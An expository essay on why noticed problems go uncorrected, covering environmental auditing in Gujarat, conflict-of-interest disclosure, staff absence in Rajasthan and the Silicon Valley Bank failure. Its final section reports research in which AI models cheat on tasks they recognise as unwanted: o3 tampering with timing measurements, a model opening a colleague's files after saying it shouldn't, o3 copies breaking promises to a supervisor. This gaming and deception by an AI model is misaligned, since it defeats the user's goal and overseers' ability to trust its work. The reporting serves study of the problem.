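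Under the rules, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a factory could not use the same auditor for more than three years in a row. But almost nobody checked the auditors' work. Factories that reported their audit fees paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

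The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
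3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of each auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories still under the old system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported only 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. The auditors had also reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, which is low enough to keep a factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found only 19 per cent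 in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore probably did not come from more honest auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For airborne particles, auditors still placed 39 per cent of their readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeated measurements.

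About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the other factories, by 0.21 standard deviations. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing led to correction where it gave factories, which controlled their own emissions, a reason to clean up.

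The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the fall, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine, since those factories had a history of violations.

Each of the changes affects at least one part of the inequality:

| Change | Part affected | How |
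| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | B falls | The factory can't promise future business or dismiss an honest auditor |
| Flat fee from a central fund | B falls, F may rise | The factory can't make the fee depend on the result, and an auditor who is struck off loses better-paid work |
| Repeated measurements | p rises | A false reading now has a one-in-five chance of a check |
| Accuracy bonus | R rises | The most accurate auditors earn 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate |

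The inequality leaves out the cost of looking, which mattered in Gujarat because many auditors hadn't been measuring properly. If looking costs C, the condition becomes R + p × F ≥ B + C. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings, so the extra pay alone would probably have achieved little.

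Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing each change on its own would have required many more factories. The bonus started a year after the rest, which provides some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but something else might have changed at the same time.

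Even a larger experiment might have produced misleading results if it had tested each change alone. Suppose again that silence is worth 60 to the supervisor and that there are no checks or rewards. Adding a reward of 20 changes nothing by itself. Neither does adding a 20 per cent chance of a check with a penalty of 200, because the expected penalty is only 40. Together they add up to 60 and the supervisor reports, but two separate trials would have shown no effect from either measure. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about their own changes, noting for example that checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win next year's work.

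India has since adopted part of the package. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) summarises national rules that assign registered auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian auditing also needs pooled fees, so that factories don't pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits focused on the riskiest sites. Random assignment makes it harder for a factory to reward a lenient auditor with future business, but without repeat audits, an auditor who reports a false reading still runs fairly little risk of being caught.

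### Telling people about the conflict

Changing who pays an auditor takes money and political effort. A cheaper and more popular remedy is to keep the payment and disclose it. For example, a doctor who takes money from a drug company tells patients about it, and they can then treat the doctor's advice with more caution.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice worse. Daylian Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, in which 147 students played either advisers or guessers. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Guessers read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high,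 and for half of those advisers, the guesser saw a note in large type under the suggestion disclosing this incentive.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers also wrote down what they privately believed, and earned money if this was accurate.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
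| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error in guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their private estimates to $7.10. Guessers discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more when they knew about the conflict (a difference that could be due to chance), which was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. They also made larger errors and earned about $1.25 a round, compared with $1.59 for guessers who didn't know.

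The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice moved the average closer to the true value, and the undisclosed conflict did guessers little harm. But with disclosure, some guesses were much too high and others much too low.

These guessers knew about the conflict, wanted to be accurate and had full control over their guesses. But like Wilson's students, they didn't know how large the influence was.

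Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate. Advisers may expect the guesser to discount their advice, and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead a guesser who has been warned, an example of *moral licensing*, in which doing something proper makes people feel freer to do something less proper. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In 2019, Sunita Sah directly replicated that paper's main study of advisers, who again gave more biased advice with disclosure. She found little or no effect on the people they advised, so the harm to recipients is less well established than the exaggeration.

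The evidence for moral licensing is also weaker than it once seemed, since many recent attempts to replicate the effect have failed. The effect may depend on having an audience. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, preregistered the prediction that it would be larger when other people are watching. Disclosure always has an audience, so licensing may be unusually likely there.

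### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in the coin experiment could not turn down the payment scheme that rewarded bad advice, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that option in *Nothing to Declare*.

The advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate of the number filled in was within ten. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers always earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosing this incentive backfired again. Advice overshot the true number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

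In the next experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to earn $5 for an accurate estimate or $10 for one that was at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would learn of their choice, 63 per cent chose the second scheme, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose their choice, 33 per cent did. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent. In a third experiment, with 248 pairs, the share of advisers who chose the conflict of interest fell similarly, from 39 to 16 per cent. Letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked nearly as well, and everyone who had turned down the conflict of interest chose to disclose that.

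Disclosure did little to improve advice from those who kept the conflict of interest. In the third experiment, these advisers overshot by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose. Advice improved overall because fewer advisers kept the conflict when they had to disclose it.

The coin and dot experiments fit the claim that noticing a problem leads people to correct it only when they have both motive and control. The coin advisers had no control over their conflict of interest, and disclosure gave them no new reason to be honest. The dot advisers could avoid the conflict, and disclosure gave them a reason to, because accepting it would make them look biased. Disclosure helped in the dot experiment by changing the advisers' motive, without requiring recipients to work out how much advice to ignore.

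The advisers' motives are harder to fit into the inequality, because anyone who measured motive only in dollars would have predicted far more conflicted advice. In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict of interest earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Of those who refused, 74 per cent gave an ethical reason. Even without disclosure, 37 per cent of advisers refused in that experiment and 61 per cent in the next.

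We could add a term G for the discomfort of misleading someone, making the condition for honesty R + p × F + G ≥ B. Disclosure would then lower G for people stuck with a conflict, who feel they have given fair warning, and raise it for people who would have to admit choosing one. This is plausible, but nobody measured G, so we risk inferring the motive from the outcome. That risk is smaller because Sah and Loewenstein predicted before the second experiment that disclosure would make advisers refuse the conflict and give ethical reasons for refusing.

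It's also unclear how far these results apply to doctors. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An adviser in the dot task who knows the right number and gives another almost certainly knows the advice is misleading, but a doctor who sincerely believes that a sponsor's drug is better may feel no discomfort, and so have no reason to refuse the money.

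Sah and Loewenstein hoped that disclosure would best deter people from the conflicts that tempt them most, because those are generally also the most embarrassing to reveal. A free holiday, for example, is more tempting than a free pen but also looks worse. Evidence on drug companies' payments to doctors suggests that temptation can outweigh embarrassment. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues of American states that required public disclosure of such payments. Payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more.

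## When those who see a problem lack the power to stop it

Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution because the state's regulator, unlike the auditors, could close a factory or cut off its utilities. People who find a fault and want it fixed usually depend on someone else to fix it, and that person may not know or care enough about it.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over it. For example, a company's executives have the right to reject a division's project proposals, but they often just approve whatever the division sends them.

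Suppose a city's bridge inspector finds a crack and recommends closing the bridge, which only the transport director can do. A director who knows nothing about cracks and thinks the inspector wants roughly what the city wants will probably sign the order. The inspector then has real authority without formal authority. But a director who has studied the report and cares more than the inspector does about avoiding traffic jams before an election may keep the bridge open. In that case the inspector has detected the fault and wants to correct it, but has no control.

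In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. An informed superior picks their own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the subordinate's recommendation, and if neither is informed, nothing happens. Let

- E be the chance that the superior is informed,
- e be the chance that the subordinate is informed, and
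- β be the chance that they have the same favourite.

In a simple version of the model, the subordinate's favourite goes ahead with probability

E × β + (1 − E) × e

Suppose a subordinate is informed 90 per cent of the time and agrees with the superior half the time. If the superior is busy and informed in only 20 per cent of cases, the subordinate succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the superior is informed in 80 per cent of cases, the probability falls to 0.58. Explaining a problem thoroughly to the boss can therefore reduce a subordinate's influence. If the two always agreed, the subordinate would do slightly better with the well-informed superior (0.98 against 0.92).

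The model fits proposals better than warnings. An uninformed superior accepts a proposal because it will probably do some good and the alternative is to do nothing. To heed a warning, the superior must give up something that seems to be going well, such as an open bridge, a profitable bank or an AI company's next release. An uninformed superior may carry on unless they believe that heeding such warnings is usually worth the loss.

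### Absent teachers and absent nurses

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, took part in two experiments on staff absence. It recorded attendance in both but paid the staff only in the first. The government paid the staff in the second.

The first experiment took place in Seva Mandir's own village schools. Each had one teacher and about 20 children, and shut when the teacher stayed away. Seva Mandir had known about the problem for years. A 1995 study had found teachers absent 40 per cent of the time, and in August 2003 the figure was 44 per cent. The charity scolded frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them, with little effect.

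Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, tested a stricter system. From September 2003, teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools had a student photograph them with the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. A teacher's monthly pay in rupees was

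500 + 50 × (days worked beyond 10)

A teacher who worked 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, the same amount that teachers at 56 comparison schools earned regardless of attendance. The researchers also visited every school once a month without warning. Over 30 months, they found teachers absent 21 per cent of the time at schools with cameras and 42 per cent at the others. About a quarter of the comparison teachers were absent more than half the time, but none of the teachers with cameras were.

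The cameras and the new pay arrived together, so the experiment doesn't directly show which of them mattered, but the pay formula offers a clue. A teacher who had worked only five days, with five left in the month, could reach ten at best and would earn 500 rupees either way. Such teachers became more likely to turn up when a new month began, while those already past ten days did not, although the cameras recorded both groups throughout. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan built a statistical model of these daily choices and concluded that the pay alone can explain the difference between the two sets of schools.

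The district's government health centres had a similar problem. A survey that began in 2002 found that the small rural centres were closed 56 per cent of the time they should have been open, mostly because the nurse hadn't come. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes what happened when Seva Mandir and the government tried to fix this.

Seva Mandir installed machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses had to stamp and sign a register three times a day. At 33 randomly chosen centres with a single nurse, they did this on Mondays, when the district had told all nurses to be at their centres. Another 39 centres had no machines. Each month, Seva Mandir sent the absence records to the health administration. Nurses who missed more than half the monitored days in a month were to lose pay for every absence recorded that month, and the administration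 was to suspend anyone who missed more than half in a second month.

Researchers again made unannounced visits. At first, the nurses with machines were present about twice as often as the others, but the difference later disappeared.

| | Teachers | Nurses at one-nurse centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who recorded attendance | Seva Mandir | Seva Mandir |
| Who controlled pay | Seva Mandir | The health administration |
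| Days recorded | Every school day | Mondays |
| Present, with and without recording: early period | 79% and 58% (first 30 months) | 59% and 30% (May to October 2006) |
| Present, with and without recording: later period | 72% and 61% (fourth year) | 43% and 43% (November 2006 to June 2007) |

By July 2007, about 25 per cent of the monitored nurses were present on Mondays, compared with about 35 per cent of the others.

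Seva Mandir was still collecting the registers and sending the results to the administration. But in the official records, which Banerjee and colleagues show for a second group of nurses, "exempt days" rose and absences did not. Exempt days were days when a nurse had official work elsewhere, and they counted as attendance. Official meetings hadn't increased, so the extra exemptions were mostly for field visits, such as surveys and immunisation work, which nobody could easily check. The nurses' supervisors at larger health centres had to verify the exemptions, and only they could know which were genuine. The district's chief medical officer had formal authority over the penalties, but these supervisors had much of the real authority.

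Some of the measurement also failed. A nurse whose machine broke didn't have to stamp again until someone from Seva Mandir met her to replace it, so she could escape monitoring by staying away. Several machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. Still, the chief medical officer was receiving graphs of the rising exemptions and could have asked about them.

Banerjee and colleagues think health officials found the scheme awkward both to keep and to cancel. It was the idea of the head of the district, whom they couldn't easily refuse, but they had to listen to the nurses' complaints. Excusing absences pleased the nurses and left the rules intact on paper. In Tirole's inequality, relief from complaints would count as a reward for silence. Seva Mandir had a motive to improve attendance but no control over pay, while the officials had control but little motive. This is an inference,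 because the supervisors refused to share their lists of exempt days, and the researchers couldn't tell whether supervisors were handing out excuses or just accepting ones the nurses had invented.

J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research centre behind both studies, concludes that such schemes quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over the penalties. That seems slightly too strong, because Seva Mandir also had some discretion over its teachers' pay but wanted its scheme to work. For instance, it credited teachers for days when a camera had broken.

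The two experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned staff to answer to a charity or to the government. Teachers lost 50 rupees for almost every day they missed, while a nurse who came half the time lost nothing. Nurses sometimes had good reasons to be elsewhere, which made false excuses easier. Most of the nurses at one-nurse centres were also permanent government employees, who are harder to discipline than teachers on short contracts. Job security probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The second group of nurses worked on yearly contracts, and although monitoring raised their attendance for longer, that effect had also vanished by the middle of 2007.

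The change over time among the nurses is better evidence than the comparison with teachers. The penalties and recording method stayed much the same while enforcement lapsed, and the unmonitored centres provide a check on seasonal changes. But researchers made only 71 Monday visits to the comparison centres, none before September 2006, so the early gap of 29 percentage points is rather uncertain.

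Better attendance also helped less at the health centres than at the schools. Children at the schools with cameras scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests after a year. But the nurses saw no more patients even while the scheme was working, perhaps because people had already given up on the centres.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors had power over Silicon Valley Bank but didn't use it in time. The bank took deposits mainly from technology and life science companies and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank the day after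 that.

The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its San Francisco branch did most of the supervision, under authority from the Board of Governors in Washington. Federal Reserve staff who hadn't supervised the bank wrote a review in less than seven weeks, finishing by the end of April. They had the benefit of hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices that a bank must fix something. That was about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The main events were these:

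| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 to 2022 | The bank repeatedly exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk | Gave advice, without a formal finding |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in its planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017, and planned an enforcement action |
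| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of how interest rates would affect income | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Net client outflows of $49 billion so far that year | Sent senior officials a memo |
| February 2023 | Significant interest rate risk | Named the bank as an example in a briefing to the Board |

Supervisors could have done more at several of these points. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that in May 2022 supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking until it fixed its weaknesses. From July 2022, the bank kept failing its own test of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals, apparently breaching a regulation. Supervisors could have ordered it to raise more cash immediately.

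The San Francisco Fed had the formal authority to change the bank's ratings by itself, but its supervisors sought agreement from the Board staff who also graded the San Francisco Fed's performance. According to the Federal Reserve's review, this may have led San Francisco to defer to them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who has delegated formal authority can no longer overrule the subordinate. But if the superior also writes the subordinate's appraisal, the subordinate may defer anyway, so the superior may never need to overrule them.

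The planned enforcement action was a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what the bank would fix. It needed input from San Francisco, two groups of Board staff and California's regulator, who also delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything. After more than seven months, it was still a draft when the bank failed. Such delays can easily happen even if everyone is fairly willing. If four offices each independently have a 70 per cent chance of being ready to sign in a given month, all four will be ready in only 24 per cent of months. Aghion and Tirole point out that requiring several superiors to agree makes it harder for them to intervene, and so gives the subordinate, in this case the bank, more real authority.

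Lack of control also weakened the supervisors' motive, because they had less reason to propose actions they expected their superiors to block. In 2021, they told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they felt that policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

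The bank's managers had the most direct control, but the bank tied their pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. When their models showed too much interest rate risk in April 2022, they changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. In October, they changed the assumptions in the withdrawal test, which made the shortfall look smaller. As with the nurses' exempt days, these changes improved the records without changing the behaviour.

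### Did the supervisors know how bad it was?

Perhaps the supervisors were slow because they weren't very worried. They rated the bank's ability to meet withdrawals as strong until August 2022, and as satisfactory after that. At the end of that month, the bank's own test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. Supervisors agreed with the bank that the problem was "operational", meaning that it needed to arrange ways to turn its securities into cash. They also postponed a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

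The 31 findings make the supervisors look better informed than they were. Going by the descriptions in the Federal Reserve's list, about 13 concerned computer systems and data, six concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and only one concerned interest rates. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors already had considerable powers but needed to focus on the core financial risks that brought the bank down. On this view, the supervisors failed mainly at detection. Like Ms. Green, they had noticed a fault without knowing how large it was.

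The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* include both explanations, and each fits a different part of the record. Misjudgment explains much of the inaction on withdrawals and interest rates, but not the delay over governance. In late 2021, the supervisory team thought the bank's governance might deserve a deficient rating. They and their colleagues at the Board decided to gather more support first, partly because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The downgrade didn't come until August 2022, and the bank never received the memorandum meant to follow it.

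Faster action on governance might not have saved the bank, because a memorandum about board oversight and internal audit wouldn't necessarily have made it sell its securities or find steadier depositors in time. The case is therefore stronger evidence that supervisors lacked effective control than that the bank collapsed because they lacked it.

A newer review puts more weight on inaction. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had wanted an outside investigation since 2023. Starling Advisory Group carried it out, and Bowman announced the first findings in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, staff "knew, or should have known" about the bank's main vulnerabilities by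 March 2022. "Should have known" also covers staff who misjudged the danger, so the wording doesn't settle the dispute.

Starling blamed unclear decision-making authority and a long-standing culture of risk aversion. According to Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*, staff thought that doing nothing was safer than making a wrong decision. This is a problem of motive as well as control. The 2023 reviewers had attributed the reluctance partly to the looser approach to regulation that began in 2018 and the policies of a former vice chair, but Starling found that neither had caused the delays.

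The reluctance seems to be older than 2018. In 2011, the Federal Reserve's inspector general studied 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the key risks but hadn't acted forcefully enough in time. A 2009 review for the New York branch criticised a focus on recognising risks instead of acting on them, and a culture of consensus that caused delay. According to its own 2023 account, the Federal Reserve never formally completed that review or a similar one at the Board, and both circulated mainly internally. The inspector general looked only at banks that had failed, so his study can't show how often waiting was harmless.

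The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports of unresolved concerns to go directly to senior officials. This shortens the reporting line, but senior officials had already heard about Silicon Valley Bank. The December 2022 memo went to San Francisco's head of supervision and a deputy director at the Board, and the Board received the briefing in February. The Federal Reserve has also given examiners more flexibility to respond to serious vulnerabilities themselves. That change might have helped more in 2022, if examiners had believed their superiors would support them.

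## AI models that recognise their own cheating and continue

An AI model that notices it is cheating on a task can usually stop without a superior's approval, because it chooses its own next action. Many models also understand what the user wanted, and some of them cheat anyway.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 to design a protein that binds to a given target, supposedly so that a manager could assess its abilities. After its designs failed seven checks, the model searched the computer for designs that a colleague had submitted. It then wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the designs, but its next action was to open the file containing them.

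### Why knowing the goal may not change the action

Language models learn much of what they know about people's wishes by learning to predict text. Developers then train them on tasks with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts and a grader (a program or another model) scores each one. Training makes the actions that scored well more likely, whether or not they fit what the user intended. Knowing the user's intention still helps the model predict what a grader will check and what a user will accept.

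*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI, gives the example of a hard programming task. An honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while an attempt to trick the grader has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the trick scores higher on average.

Suppose the model at first tries the trick in only 100 of 1,000 attempts. About 50 of those succeed, along with 90 of the 900 honest attempts. If training then made the model behave like its 140 successful attempts, it would try the trick 36 per cent of the time. Two more rounds would raise this to 74 and then 93 per cent. Real training is more complicated but pushes in the same direction. The calculation is the same whether or not the model knows the trick is unwanted.

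Tom Everitt and colleagues gave a general theory of this problem in their 2017 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the system receives. A working program might earn 1 on both, while a successful trick has a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. If training uses only the observed reward, it treats them the same, and more attempts don't help because every successful trick also receives a 1.

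Developers can change this calculation by adding a second check for tricks. If it catches a share *d* of the successful tricks and scores them 0, a trick scores 0.5 × (1 − *d*) on average. This is less than the 0.1 for honest work only when *d* exceeds 0.8. If caught tricks score −1 instead, the check needs to catch just over 40 per cent of the successful ones. As in Tirole's inequality, a larger penalty can make up for a less reliable check, although the model may also learn to cheat in ways the check doesn't detect.

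### What METR found in 2025

By June 2025, models were cheating on tests in ways they could themselves identify as unwanted. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program. Its code found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the measurement of the program's speed.

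METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its hacks acceptable.

METR also tried different instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. o3 still planned a hack in most runs when told to solve the task the intended way, when told not to cheat, and when told not to reward hack, and these instructions made almost no difference. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent.

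METR cautions that a model may see such tasks as something like a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. The research scenario was also still rather contrived, and o3 may have realised that nothing was at stake. The game explanation fits the tasks on which o3 defended its hacks, but it fits the ten "no" answers less well, since a model that thought tricks were welcome would presumably say that the user wanted them.

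How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR found hacks in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from a second collection. Overall, hacking was more than 43 times as common in the second collection, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program or because the tasks were harder.

METR had also paid people to get high scores on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People could cheat more easily, for example by starting the clock late, and occasionally did. Still, most of them seem to have had a motive for honesty that outweighed the money, like the advisers who turned down a conflict of interest in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments.

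### How often models cheat now

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent.

Phan and colleagues had found a similar spread in September. Their benchmark, CheatBench, gives models difficult assignments and leaves a way to cheat within reach, such as another candidate's answer. Three of the models appear in both comparisons:

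| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

A model's cheating rate can vary a lot with the circumstances. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 per cent of CheatBench's mathematics runs but never in its writing, drawing or board game tasks. The rate for Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, rose from 42 to 97 per cent when Phan and colleagues changed its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Telling models to do their own work, or simply "Don't cheat!", sometimes reduced cheating substantially, unlike in METR's test of o3, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of these reminders.

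TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants the cheating rate to be very close to zero because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) have many opportunities to cheat each day. Even an agent that cheats on 0.8 per cent of its opportunities has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100, if each opportunity is independent of the others.

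The spread between models suggests that developers can train the motive to work honestly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, had already found smaller differences among 13 older models, with reward-hacking rates ranging from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

But a model can also have a low rate of cheating for other reasons. If it can do the work properly, it has less to gain from cheating. In OpenAI's programming example, an honest attempt that passed 60 per cent of the time would succeed more often than the trick. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. CheatBench provides some evidence against this, since models cheated no less often in runs where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested.

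Changes between one company's models help rule out some of these explanations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. By December, a later OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. However, the tests were different, and the later model was probably more capable.

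*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and, in simulations, took potentially harmful actions to get them. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic also reports evidence that adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating. Training therefore seems able to strengthen or weaken the motive to cheat.

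### Doing what the grader rewards

A model may act honestly only because it expects a grader to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

Researchers took copies of o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training, then trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

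| Copy of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both late copies had made the same promise and were equally able to keep it, but they differed in which choice they believed would score well. This difference changed the rate of broken promises by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the early copies. The comparison is close to the one proposed earlier, between detectors who differ only in motive.

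The late copies also sided with the grader against their developer, because the developer's leadership always wanted the opposite. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a late copy called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

However, copies didn't always recall what both parties wanted, so some may have broken the promise without having the leadership's view in mind. A simpler test gave a similar result. When the documents described preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, copies from later in training increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices among those other three changed comparatively little.

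Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained in reward hacking. The grader's supposed preference changed its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning to cheat on particular tests may therefore make a model more inclined to follow graders in general.

### Paying models to confess

If models follow rewards, developers could reward them for admitting what they did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, OpenAI asks it for a *confession*, a report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score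 never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to a hack keeps any reward it got from the hack.

Barak and colleagues argue that admitting a hack is easier than lying about it. A model that hacked on purpose can point to what it did, so the grader only has to check that fault instead of searching the whole answer. Even if a false denial fools the grader half the time, the model does better by admitting the hack as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time.

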